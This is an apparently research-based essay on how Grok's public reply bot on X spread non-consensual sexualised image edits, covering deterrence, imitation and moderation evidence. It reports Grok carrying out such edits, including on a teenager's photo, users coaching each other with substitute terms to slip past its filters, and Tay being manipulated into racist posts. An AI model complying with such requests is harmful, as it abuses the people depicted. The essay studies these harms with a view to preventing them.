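The number of images fell after the paywall of January 9, which suggests that many requesters did not want the images enough to pay for a subscription. This supports the idea that friction affects how many images people make.

But fear of being traced, as well as the fee, may have made some people stop. CIR points out that subscribers give X their billing details, which makes them easier to identify and makes it harder for people X bans to return under another name. The fall also doesn't show what effect displaying the pictures in public had, because Grok's pictures appeared in public replies both before and after the paywall. The block of January 14 came too soon after the paywall to separate their effects.

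X could still learn more from its own records by comparing subscribers with non-subscribers. People without a subscription lost the public bot but could still make pictures for free in private and post them by hand. Subscribers could still make and publish a picture in one step, so any fall in their output over the same days would show how much interest was fading anyway. If non-subscribers' output fell much further, the difference would be a fair estimate of what the public bot had added.

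An experiment would be better. X could give a random half of its users a private preview with buttons to post or discard the picture, and let Grok publish directly for the rest. To avoid harming anyone, it could refuse every sexualised request in both groups and count the attempts. That would show whether direct publication attracts more of these requests. X could also count how many harmless edits the preview group discards, to learn how often people change their minds after seeing a result.

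### Existing supply and displacement

The marginal risk of the reply bot depends on what its users would have done without it. They had plenty of alternatives. Clothoff, one of the best-known undressing sites, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring, according to Indicator. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools since September 10. In an earlier lawsuit against the operators of several sites, the San Francisco City Attorney (2024) put their combined traffic at more than 200 million visits in six months. These counts cover different sites and measure visits rather than images made, but anyone determined to make NSII could already do so. For this reason, 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes the wave as an escalation of an old practice.

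If X restricts Grok, some users may go elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The forum MrDeepfakes shut down a week later. The paper examines what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, which it calls Website A and Website B.

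They estimated what would have happened on each forum without the law and the shutdown. To do this, they combined the forum's other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had followed the same path as its deepfake sections before April 28. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the effect. As a check, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected.

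The deepfake section of Website A gained an average of 737 posts a week over the estimate, along with 111 newly active contributors. Website B gained 103 posts a week in its AI-made images category, but its fakes and celebrities categories showed no significant change. 4chan's adult request board gained almost 3,300. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% opened with a request for NSII, and requesters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

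The study gives good evidence that the law and the shutdown did not suppress activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. Posts on Website A began to climb in mid-March, before the House voted, and 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so a general boom in AI image-making that spring would look like an effect of the law.

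Migration from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the growth. That site had about 48,700 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if it was several times busier by the end, its users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on Website A and thousands more on 4chan. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe both net growth and displacement.

They also tested expected enforcement more than actual enforcement, because the Act did not require platforms to remove images until May 2026. Forum users seem to have understood the Act's limits. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that they knew the law covers platforms and people who share pictures, but not people who request them or teach others how to make them.

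People who post on such forums are unusually committed, and they would probably find another tool if Grok refused them. Some did not want the public bot. One Telegram user complained that people who used Grok under women's posts would ruin it for everyone, and said they should keep to private groups. The reply bot added little or nothing to the risk posed by someone like him.

Casual users who asked for a bikini edit because the button was free and the photo was in front of them have much less reason to seek out an undressing site once the button was paywalled. Traffic to those sites in January could test this. A jump after the paywall would suggest that users had moved to them, while no change would suggest that most people just stopped.

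## Whether an audience restrains or encourages the person asking

The Telegram user who wanted to keep fake nudes in private groups was afraid of attention, but many people on X asked for such pictures from their own accounts, where anyone reading the thread could see the request. Some of them may not have thought about being seen. For those who did, there are plausible arguments both that an audience restrains them and that it encourages them.

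### Deterrence and reward

The deterrence argument starts from the risk of exposure:

1. A public request appears under the requester's account name.
2. Requesters expect the people who see an abusive request to disapprove of it or punish it.
3. People are less likely to do something if they expect disapproval or punishment.
4. Publishing requests therefore reduces misuse.

The reward argument starts from the people who enjoy the result:

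1. Some requesters expect the people who see an abusive request to approve of it.
2. Platforms count approval in likes, reposts and views, so these requesters can see how much of it they have won.
3. People do more of what wins approval.
4. Publishing requests therefore increases misuse.

Both arguments assume that people care how others will react, but they differ on whose reaction the requester has in mind. Different requesters think of different people, so both arguments can be right.

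An audience can therefore raise or lower the total number of abusive pictures. Suppose 100 people would each make one in private. If publicity deters 70 of them but the other 30 make four each for the applause, the total rises to 120 even though far fewer people take part. Something like this could be happening on X, where a small group of repeat requesters made a large share of the pictures that Fontana and colleagues confirmed.

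An audience also prevents less misuse overall if people can use the product privately, because someone too embarrassed to tag Grok can ask in the chat window instead.

### One man and one request in four settings

Suppose a man wants to see a woman from his office in a bikini. She has posted a holiday photo on X, and he knows that Grok will edit it wherever he asks.

In Grok's private chat, nobody a user knows can scold or congratulate them for requesting a picture. They will request one if they want it for its own sake and their conscience allows it.

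If a man asks the AI under a woman's post from a pseudonymous account, strangers can scold him, but he can abandon the name they know him by. His main worries are that X will suspend the account or that somebody will identify him. The pseudonym protects him from criticism much more than it reduces his rewards, because a pseudonymous account can collect likes and followers as well as any other.

If he used his real name and his colleagues followed him, the woman would see the request, and his manager might too. He would almost certainly not make it, even if he would have made it in the private chat.

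In the last setting, his followers are people who frequently post such edits. They would not think less of him for asking and may admire him for it. He might even ask for something more degrading than he himself wanted, because an ordinary bikini picture would not impress them.

The request is public in three of these settings, but people are least likely to make it in one of them and perhaps most likely to make it in another. An assessor who knows only that a setting is public can therefore predict little about how its users will behave.

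On X, one reply can reach all of these people at once, and the requester may misjudge who is reading. But most requesters probably had little reason to think of their colleagues. Bouchaud looked at the profiles of people who asked Grok for images in the last week of December. Only 30.2% had a face in their profile picture and 27% had a first name in their username, so at least about 43% had neither. Some of the faces and names must also have been false. The first premise of the deterrence argument therefore holds only weakly, because a request can be traced to an account but often not to a person.

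### What anonymity explains

The idea that people behave worse when they are anonymous is much older than generative AI. *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) describes how people say and do things online that they would not say or do face to face. Some become kinder or more open, while others become cruel or visit places online that they would never go to in person.

Suler proposed six reasons people are less restrained online. They can hide their identity. They cannot see one another's faces, even when they know one another's names. They do not have to deal with a reply straight away. They may experience the other person as a voice in their own head. They may treat online life as a game with its own rules. And signs of authority, such as dress and surroundings, are missing.

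Suler's article is theoretical, with no data, so it cannot show how much each cause matters. But if Suler is roughly right, making a request public reduces disinhibition too little to support the deterrence argument. A man who tags Grok under his real name has given up his anonymity, but he still cannot see the woman's face when she finds the picture, and he can close the app before she answers. Another of Suler's causes is treating online behavior as a game, which a public thread may encourage if everyone around him treats the edits that way.

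Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, tested whether people's aggression in online comments was related to showing their real names. They analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions posted on the German website openPetition between 2010 and 2013. People who signed had to give the site their real name but could hide it from other users, and 29.2% of commenters did so. The researchers measured aggression using a list of 1,481 insults, swear words and expressions of disgust. About a fifth of the comments contained at least one of these terms.

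Commenters who showed their names were very slightly more aggressive than those who hid them, using roughly one extra aggressive word in every 40 comments. The difference also appeared among comments on the same petition, so angrier petitions attracting more named commenters can't fully explain it.

The difference in aggression between named and anonymous commenters was larger on controversial petitions, on petitions connected with a scandal, and among commenters who used the language of fairness. Once Rost and colleagues allowed for these factors, they found no general difference between the two groups. Their explanation is that people who believe they are defending a moral rule have nothing to hide, and that a real name makes their criticism more convincing. Using a real name can also raise their standing among friends who like and share their comments, according to the University of Zurich's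 *Trolls often waive their anonymity online*. In it, Stahel warns that abolishing anonymity might even increase online outrage.

The study is good evidence against the simple claim that real names make people civil, but it is a poor guide to how many people would publicly ask an AI to undress a colleague. Only 4% of the petitions targeted an individual. The rest opposed organisations such as governments or companies, and swearing at a public broadcaster is very different from sexualising a neighbour. The anonymous commenters had also given their names to the site, so they were hidden from other readers but still traceable. Rost and colleagues also point out that commenters surrounded by opponents might be less willing to show their names than those surrounded by supporters.

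The finding fits one group of Grok's users better than the rest. Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* describes how the owner of an account with more than 180,000 followers told Grok to remove three women's headscarves and dress them in revealing outfits. He later boasted that Grok "makes Muslim women look normal". He seems to have regarded the edit as a political statement that his followers would enjoy. Knowing that others can see their requests is unlikely to deter people like him.

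### What likes change

Approval on Twitter seemed to encourage one kind of hostile post, the expression of moral outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger or disgust at something the writer considers wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. If a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user was likely to express 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how often the user tweeted, their number of followers, and how much outrage they had expressed in the previous week.

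An effect of that size could not explain a wave like January's, though it might add up over many posts. The effect was also smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer.

Since past tweets cannot prove that likes caused the change, Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network. They then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average.

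People who had just seen a mostly outraged feed first chose an outraged tweet, by odds of about five to one. Those who had seen a neutral feed tended to choose a neutral tweet first, but their odds of choosing outrage then rose by about 10% with each round. So participants learned what people in the network liked both from other people's posts and from the likes they received themselves.

The experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards. They are weaker evidence of how much people want the reward, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. Outrage is also often justified, and someone who becomes angrier about an airline's treatment of a passenger is no closer to abusing a stranger.

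Studies of hate and toxicity are closer to the misuse of Grok, but their results conflict. *Social Approval and Network Homophily as Motivators of Online Toxicity* reports that users became more toxic after receiving more likes, retweets and replies. The Conversation's *Online likes for toxic social media posts* describes similar research on newspaper discussion sites, where people posted more antisocial comments after earlier ones were upvoted.

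On two platforms known for extreme content, researchers did not find this pattern. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler. The number of upvotes on a hateful post did not predict hate speech in the user's next post or over the following six months, although results for comments differed. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tracked the users behind a thousand hateful posts on Gab through 1.2 million later posts. Likes were followed by less toxic posts in the short term. Dislikes were followed by more hateful posts, both immediately and over the next three months.

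The Gab results are hard to reconcile with either argument, because users' next posts were less hateful after likes and more hateful after dislikes. Part of the drop after likes may be statistical. Yang and colleagues started from hateful posts, and a person's next post after an unusually hateful one tends to be milder whatever the response. They found the same drop when nobody responded, as one would expect if likes had little effect. The rise after dislikes is harder to dismiss, though the most committed users may attract more dislikes.

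Brady and colleagues' work suggests one way to reconcile these studies. On Twitter, likes had less influence on users whose networks were politically extreme, perhaps because those users could already see that outrage was normal. The same may have been true of Parler and Gab users. If so, likes would matter most to people who are still finding out what their audience will accept, presumably including many of those who tried bikini edits in January. Nobody has tested this on requests to an image generator.

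X's design may also make approval easier to notice than disapproval, since an unpopular post just shows fewer likes. Brady and colleagues found that users in both of their Twitter samples posted more outrage after unexpectedly good feedback, but users in only one sample posted less after unexpectedly poor feedback. They suggest that the way platforms display feedback may explain the difference. Critics can leave angry replies, but a requester who wanted to annoy people may count those as a success.

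When a reply bot posts the picture, some of the approval goes to the bot's account instead of the requester's. Grok posted the picture of the three women that Tenbarge describes, so Grok's post got the more than 700,000 views. The man who had asked for the picture posted a screenshot in another thread along with his boast. A platform could try to weaken the reward by hiding likes on altered pictures of people, but it could not stop requesters from claiming credit by posting screenshots elsewhere.

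### Grok in private and in public

If an audience strongly deters misuse, people should ask Grok for worse things in private than in public. Findings by journalists and researchers in January seem to support this. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* is based partly on about 1,200 links to pages from Grok's website and app, about 800 of which contained images or videos. This material included photorealistic videos of sex and sexual violence, some showing real celebrities. The pictures Grok posted on X were much less explicit.

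AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found a growing contrast between Grok on X and Grok's own website and app. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half in Christmas week to below 10% by January 13 and 14, while the website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts.

But the outputs differ for reasons unrelated to what people are willing to ask. The app had a video generator that X lacked, and xAI allowed more explicit material in the app. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Musk has defended this policy, saying that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. If two people made the same explicit request, one in the app and one on X, and only the app carried it out, the app's users would seem more extreme. Some people did make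 extreme requests in public. Bouchaud found users asking for sexually explicit edits under a photo that a teenager had posted of herself, and Grok complied.

For other kinds of content, the public account was more permissive than the app. The American nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the app, the website and the public account, and reports in *Grok and @grok on X* that the public account tolerated more abuse, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Neither the app nor the public account is therefore safer across all kinds of misuse.

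The links WIRED examined are also an unusual sample of private use. Images made in the app stay private unless the user shares them, and these had become visible through Google or a forum for deepfake pornography, so at least some of the makers had shown them to somebody. Heise adds that users apparently assumed the material was not public. The collection could be more extreme than ordinary private use, because people on such forums compete to get past the filters, or less extreme, because people keep the worst pictures to themselves.

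People who generate images privately can also have an approving audience. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that users of a dark web forum boasted about using Grok's image tool to make sexual imagery of girls aged 11 to 13. They hid from the public and the police but still wanted other members to admire what they had done. A closed forum gives them that admiration with much less risk of exposure, so they have little reason to use a public feed.

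People usually summon the public bot under someone else's words or picture, which is a clearer difference. In Bouchaud's sample, about 93% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies to someone else's post. Of the images Grok made, 94% showed a person and only 6% showed a public figure that Google's Gemini model recognised. Most of the other people shown were probably ordinary users or people with small followings, though Gemini will have missed some public figures and some of the people were probably invented.

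Private use of Grok is therefore plausibly more extreme, and public use more often aimed at someone who will see it. The claim about public use has better support, because a reply puts the picture in front of the person who posted the original. There is no comparable count for private use. Fontana and colleagues studied only public conversations, and WIRED's links cannot show how often people in the app edit a photo of somebody they know.

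Even a complete count would leave the problem of self-selection. Men who want pornography have reason to use the app, while men who want to humiliate a woman have reason to reply to her post, so the two surfaces would contain different kinds of misuse even if being watched had no effect on anyone. To isolate the effect of the audience, a study would have to compare the same people on both surfaces.

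People also choose what to publish after a conversation ends. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Grok and three other chatbots made public through share links. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, a large collection of logged conversations with ChatGPT.

The gap between the shared conversations and WildChat may mostly reflect who used each service, though some people surely do keep their uglier conversations to themselves. The same tool flagged only 3.08% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of logged conversations. That rate differs from WildChat's by about as much as the shared conversations' rate does, even though neither LMSYS-Chat-1M nor WildChat depended on share links. WildChat's users had also agreed to let researchers keep their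 conversations in return for free access, so their conversations weren't fully private.

### Midjourney's public default

The image generator Midjourney might be the best example of an audience restraining users. When it opened to the public in 2022, people typed their requests into shared channels on the chat service Discord, where everyone in the channel could see the resulting pictures. Subscribers to the more expensive plans could hide their work with a setting called Stealth Mode. Midjourney attracted millions of people, and no wave of sexual abuse like the one on X is known to have followed.

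The main reason Midjourney's founder, David Holz, gave for having users work in public was creativity rather than restraint. He argued that people alone with an empty text box tend to ask for something dull, such as a dog, while people in a group build on one another's ideas. He wanted users to copy each other, but they can copy bad ideas as well as good ones.

Midjourney also moderated more strictly than Grok did in January. It prohibited nudity and gore, blocked many words in requests and banned people who broke its rules, which covered hidden pictures as well as public ones. Most of the people watching were hobbyists who had come to make their own pictures. A picture mocking a neighbour would appear in a busy channel that the neighbour had probably never heard of. Any of these differences could explain Midjourney's milder record, even if the audience had no effect.

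Comparing Midjourney's public users with its Stealth Mode users would not show whether an audience restrains or encourages misuse either, because people choose whether to pay for privacy. Some who pay have something to hide, while others are designers protecting unpublished work. Midjourney does not appear to have published abuse rates for the two groups.

The public default did not prevent every kind of misuse. In March 2023, people used Midjourney to make two of the best-known AI fakes of that year, pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. Both makers talked openly about the pictures. They thought of them as jokes, and an audience does little to deter people who are not ashamed of what they are doing.

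## How visible requests lead other people to copy them

People who see an abusive request may try one themselves. David Holz wanted Midjourney's users to learn from one another's pictures, and misuse can spread the same way.

Suppose a woman posts a selfie on X, a stranger tags Grok to ask for a bikini edit, and Grok posts the picture. A man scrolling past may learn for the first time that this is possible. He also sees how to word the request, because the one that worked is directly above the picture. And he gets the impression that other people accept it, because the post is still up, the stranger still has an account and a few people have liked it. That impression can be wrong, since the post may be up only because no moderator has looked at it yet.

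Strangers learn none of this from a private chat. If someone else on the man's train makes the same picture in Grok's app, the man never finds out. People who make such pictures privately do teach one another on forums, but a learner has to go there, while people scrolling a feed come across the same lesson without looking for it.

### How one person can decide whether a crowd joins in

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as whether to join a riot. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. As a riot grows, joining becomes less risky because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Similarly, someone who worries that X will suspend his account for a request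 may think suspension is less likely when he sees many others making similar requests.

Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

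If r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). For example, if 60% have joined by one step, everyone with a threshold of 60% or lower will have joined by the next. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

In a private chat, nobody sees anyone else's requests, so only people with a threshold of 0 act, which is one person in each of Granovetter's crowds. Making the action public raises the number of people who act from 1 to 100 in the first crowd but leaves it at 1 in the second. In this model, therefore, visibility does not multiply misuse by a fixed amount, and an assessor could not work out the increase from how tempted the average user is.

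Real thresholds are unlikely to be evenly spaced. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of 100 drawn from a single population, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. In about a quarter of the crowds, nearly everyone joined, while the rest stalled. The crowds differed only in which people happened to be in them.

But Macy and Evtushenko also argue that the original model treats people's thresholds as too exact, since nobody waits for precisely 25 others. They gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or too late, averaging about 3%, and let people drop out after joining. With that change, everyone in crowds of 100 from the same population ended up taking part, because some people acted early by chance and filled in for the missing instigators. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation faster,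 while groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

This makes the outlook for a large platform worse but somewhat more predictable. X has so many users that somebody will always go first, and a wave is then likely if enough others are nearly willing. However, everyone in these simulations could see the whole crowd, whereas people on X mostly see their own feeds, so the platform may behave more like many small groups. Both papers are also theoretical, and neither measured anyone's real threshold.

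### The same launch, eight times

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment with 14,341 real people, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers. On a music website built by the researchers, participants could play, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the people who saw download counts into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero, so they effectively launched the same songs eight times.

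In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose without seeing the download counts. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. Songs that the group without counts liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When a second experiment ranked the songs by downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

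The Music Lab experiment shows that social influence can change which option wins. It is weaker evidence of how many people will take part, since everyone had come to listen to music. It could help explain why the January craze was for bikini edits rather than some other kind of picture, but not why there was a craze at all. The ranking result is the most relevant to social feeds, which typically give popular posts more prominence.

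An assessor who looks at a previous launch sees only one of the ways it could have gone. In May 2025, only dozens of people seemed to be using Grok to undress women, but by January it was posting thousands of such pictures an hour. X had made editing easier in between, so luck does not fully explain the change, but the quiet months were still weak evidence that the reply bot was safe. Stricter safeguards probably explain much of why @NanoBanana, Google's image bot on X, has not had a comparable wave, but an assessor cannot rule out luck from a single launch.

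### When ordinary people copy bad behaviour

People might be slower to copy abuse than to download a popular song, which harms nobody. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017) with 667 Americans hired online. Participants first took a quiz that was either easy or nearly impossible, to put them in a good or bad mood. They then had to comment on an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. The first three comments under the article were civil for half of the participants and trolling for the rest, such as calling Clinton a "soon-to-be felon".

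Two raters who did not know which version each participant had seen then judged the new comments. They counted insults, swearing and deliberately irritating or irrelevant remarks as trolling.

| Mood after the quiz | Share of trolling after civil comments | Share of trolling after troll comments |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 35% | 47% |
| Bad | 49% | 68% |

The paper's text swaps the 47% and the 49%, but the order here fits its statistical model, in which troll comments raised the odds of trolling by 68% and a bad mood by 89%. Every participant had to post, so the experiment measured how people behave once they join a discussion. It didn't test whether seeing troll comments draws in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

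Cheng and colleagues examined 16.5 million comments on the news site CNN.com, using other readers' reports of abuse to identify trolling. About a quarter of the reported comments came from people with no earlier reports against them. When readers had reported the first comment in a discussion, they reported 3.1% of later comments by other people, compared with 1.7% in similar discussions where the first comment was not reported. When they had reported all of the first three comments, the share was 7.1%.

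Some articles make people angrier than others, so the researchers also compared pairs of threads under the same article. Readers reported 9.6% of later comments in threads that began with a reported comment and 5.9% in the others. This relative difference is smaller than in the earlier comparison, but it is more convincing because differences between articles can't explain it.

Part of the spread of incivility must still be retaliation. Someone who swears back at a troll has not learned that trolling is acceptable. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) acknowledge in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that other research on whether incivility spreads has been mixed, with some studies finding no effect.

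These results mainly concern how people learn that insults are acceptable, since everybody already knows how to write one. People who see a successful request to an image generator may also learn that the request works and what to type. This is a reason to expect image requests to spread more easily than insults, though no experiment has compared the two.

### From Tay to Grok

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that replied to users in public. People discovered that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and within hours they had it posting racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft withdrew Tay in about a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Anyone on Twitter could see which tricks had worked, but some users were also organising on forums such as 4chan, so it is hard to know how much people learned from Tay's posts.

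An earlier launch was also a poor guide to what would happen with Tay. Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had tens of millions of users and had not caused a comparable scandal. However, Chinese users faced much tighter controls on what they could post, so the different outcomes were not due to luck alone.

Nana Nwachukwu, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, documented X users coaching one another on how to word requests for sexualised edits. In a private chat with an AI, no strangers are present to offer that help. Her examples don't show how many users needed the coaching.

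Repeated wording is another possible sign of copying. The requests that CIR collected in January included dozens of near-identical, copy-and-paste instructions. But people who want the same thing often use the same few words, and CIR's keyword search favoured repetition. A long instruction that recurs word for word is better evidence, although one person pasting it under many photos would produce the same pattern.

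People probably did not need to copy each other's wording in early January, when Grok would act on a plain request. Copying becomes more useful once a filter blocks the obvious words. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents that identified substitute terms people used to get past Grok's safeguards. A newcomer would be unlikely to guess some of these terms, but could copy them from a thread where they had just worked. Tighter safeguards may therefore reduce successful requests while making each visible success more useful to other people.

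### Did people copy one another or Elon Musk?

Another explanation for the January wave is that many people tried the feature independently after Musk publicised it to his enormous following and journalists spread the news further. In that case, strangers would hardly have influenced one another.

The practice was already spreading when Musk shared his bikini picture on December 31. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for requests of this kind and found that the first recent one to succeed was posted on December 17 by an account based in Canada. It found more on December 27, including several by one user under different people's posts, and hundreds by December 30. The search could find only posts that were still up and matched its terms, so the practice may have started earlier.

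But hundreds of requests are very few compared with what followed. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's daily output of images rose about fourteenfold from December 31. The sudden jump suggests that one message reached many people at once, since strangers copying one another would probably produce a more gradual rise. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) likewise credits Musk with starting the viral trend. The timing is not conclusive, because X had introduced its easier editing feature only two days earlier and people were on holiday.

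News coverage is a weaker explanation for how the surge started. PetaPixel, a photography news site, had written about the new tool on December 29, but mostly as a concern for photographers and artists. Reuters published its count of bikini requests on January 2, when the surge was already under way. Later articles may have kept the surge going, since more people learned from them what Grok would do.

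Musk's promotion also worked partly through imitation. He publicly asked Grok for the picture, Grok posted it, and he replied "Perfect". His followers could see that the edit was possible and roughly how to ask for it. They could also see that the platform's owner approved, which must have been more persuasive than a few likes from strangers.

Musk had asked for a picture of himself, so people who sexualised a stranger were going well beyond his example. Some probably thought of it themselves, as users had in May, but the hundreds of earlier requests gave the others a closer example to copy than Musk's post. According to PetaPixel, the trend began with famous figures and then moved to people who were not famous, and some users uploaded photos from outside X just for Grok to edit. Most plausibly, users were already copying one another on a small scale, and Musk's post and the easier tool then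 brought in many more people.

X could test whether seeing an abusive request succeed leads other people to copy it, because Grok often fails to answer posts that tag it. If some of those failures had purely technical causes, X could compare threads where the first abusive request produced a picture with threads where a technical failure prevented one. More requests from new people in the threads with pictures would show the effect of seeing a success. Musk's post and the news coverage should have raised requests about equally in both groups, so they probably wouldn't explain the difference.

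### Posted rules, deleted posts and visible refusals

If people learn from a thread what others accept, a platform can also use the thread to state its rules. In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2016) reports an experiment on Reddit's science forum, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. He published the experiment in full in 2019. Over 29 days and 2,190 discussions, software pinned the rules to the top of some discussions but not others, and the moderators arranged not to know which.

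Where the rules appeared, first-time commenters were 8 percentage points more likely to follow them. Newcomers also posted 70% more comments, so total rule-breaking may have increased. In the month before, moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. At that rate, they would remove 52 of every 100 comments posted without the rules. With the rules, they would remove 44% of 170 comments, or about 75. Matias could not tell whether the rules changed people's behavior or attracted different people.

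Messages about norms do not always help. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people in a simulated social feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, while others encouraged empathy or reflection. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts. Participants saw the message when they entered the platform, whereas the rules on Reddit stayed at the top of the discussion and moderators visibly enforced them. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

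The evidence for deleting the bad example is stronger. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement, and usually deleted those above a cut-off. Comments just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so the researchers could treat deletion there as almost random.

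In threads with 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment led to about 0.95 fewer later violations, a fall of roughly 60% from the 1.5 or so in threads just below the cut-off for deletion. Other people in the thread also broke the rules less. The number of later comments fell by nearly half, so deletion worked partly by shortening the conversation. It had no detectable effect in longer threads.

Facebook did not tell other users when it deleted a comment, so they did not see anyone punished. The effect of deletion therefore seems to have come from removing the example. Hiding a comment, which left it visible to people who chose to display all comments, had no clear benefit, though the comments Facebook hid were milder than those it deleted.

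Suppose Grok publicly refuses a request, replying under the woman's selfie that it will not sexualise a real person. Readers learn from the reply, as they would from a posted rule, that the request is unacceptable, and they also see that it did not work. But the abusive request is still visible, and many people enjoy outwitting a chatbot. Some may take the refusal as a challenge, especially if Grok explains exactly which part of the request was the problem.

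No published experiment appears to have measured how a chatbot's public refusals affect onlookers, and the evidence from X after January is only suggestive. After the second restrictions, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made other sexualised edits. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, few of the successful requests involved swimwear, while more than a quarter asked for a specific sexualised costume, such as a bunny suit. Users may have seen bikini requests fail and switched to clothes that worked, but the sample contains only successful requests, so it would look much the same if they had kept asking for bikinis without success.

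Grok's silence may also affect people differently from an outright refusal. Someone who sees an unanswered request cannot tell whether Grok has a rule against it or is just slow. In Granovetter's terms, the request might still encourage others, because they can see that one more person was willing to ask.

Current evidence supports deleting a request more strongly than replying with any message, so a platform that blocks the picture should also remove the request from the thread. X could test whether a public refusal works better than silence by refusing every sexualised request and randomly varying the response. In some threads, Grok would post a short refusal. In others, it would notify only the requester, and X would either leave the request up or remove it. If new people made more attempts in threads with public refusals than in those where the request stayed up without a public reply,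 that would suggest they were treating refusals as a challenge.

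## What changes when the output is a reply to someone

When somebody tags a bot under another user's post, the bot's answer reaches that user as well as the person who asked. Deleting an abusive request can stop other people from copying it, but the target may already have seen it.

### From the tag to the notification

Suppose the user from the first example tags a bot under his neighbour's photo. His reply sets off five steps, each adding a risk that a private chat lacks.

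| Step | What happens | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | The user replies to the neighbour's post and types a request | A passing stranger can use the neighbour's photo without saving or uploading it |
| Gathering | The system passes the request to the model, with the photo and other posts from the thread | Hostile posts by other people can shape the answer |
| Answering | The model writes a text or edits the photo | Several people can each add a part of an abusive edit |
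| Posting | The bot's account publishes the result in the thread | The answer can look like a neutral verdict on the neighbour |
| Notifying | The platform alerts people in the thread who have notifications on | The neighbour may find out in front of people they know |

### The target's own post as raw material

The target's post usually supplies the photo for the edit, and it also identifies the person, because the fake picture appears in the thread below their name, profile and caption. When a fake picture is shared in a private group, most members may not recognise the face.

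Deleting the photo afterwards does little to help the target. When a user deletes a post on X, the replies to it stay up, including any picture Grok has made, so the fake can remain online after the original is gone.

### Finding out in front of other people

X normally notifies people when somebody replies to their post, so a target may learn about a fake picture from an alert on their phone. Relatives, friends and colleagues who follow the target may come across it just by opening the thread to see the original photo.

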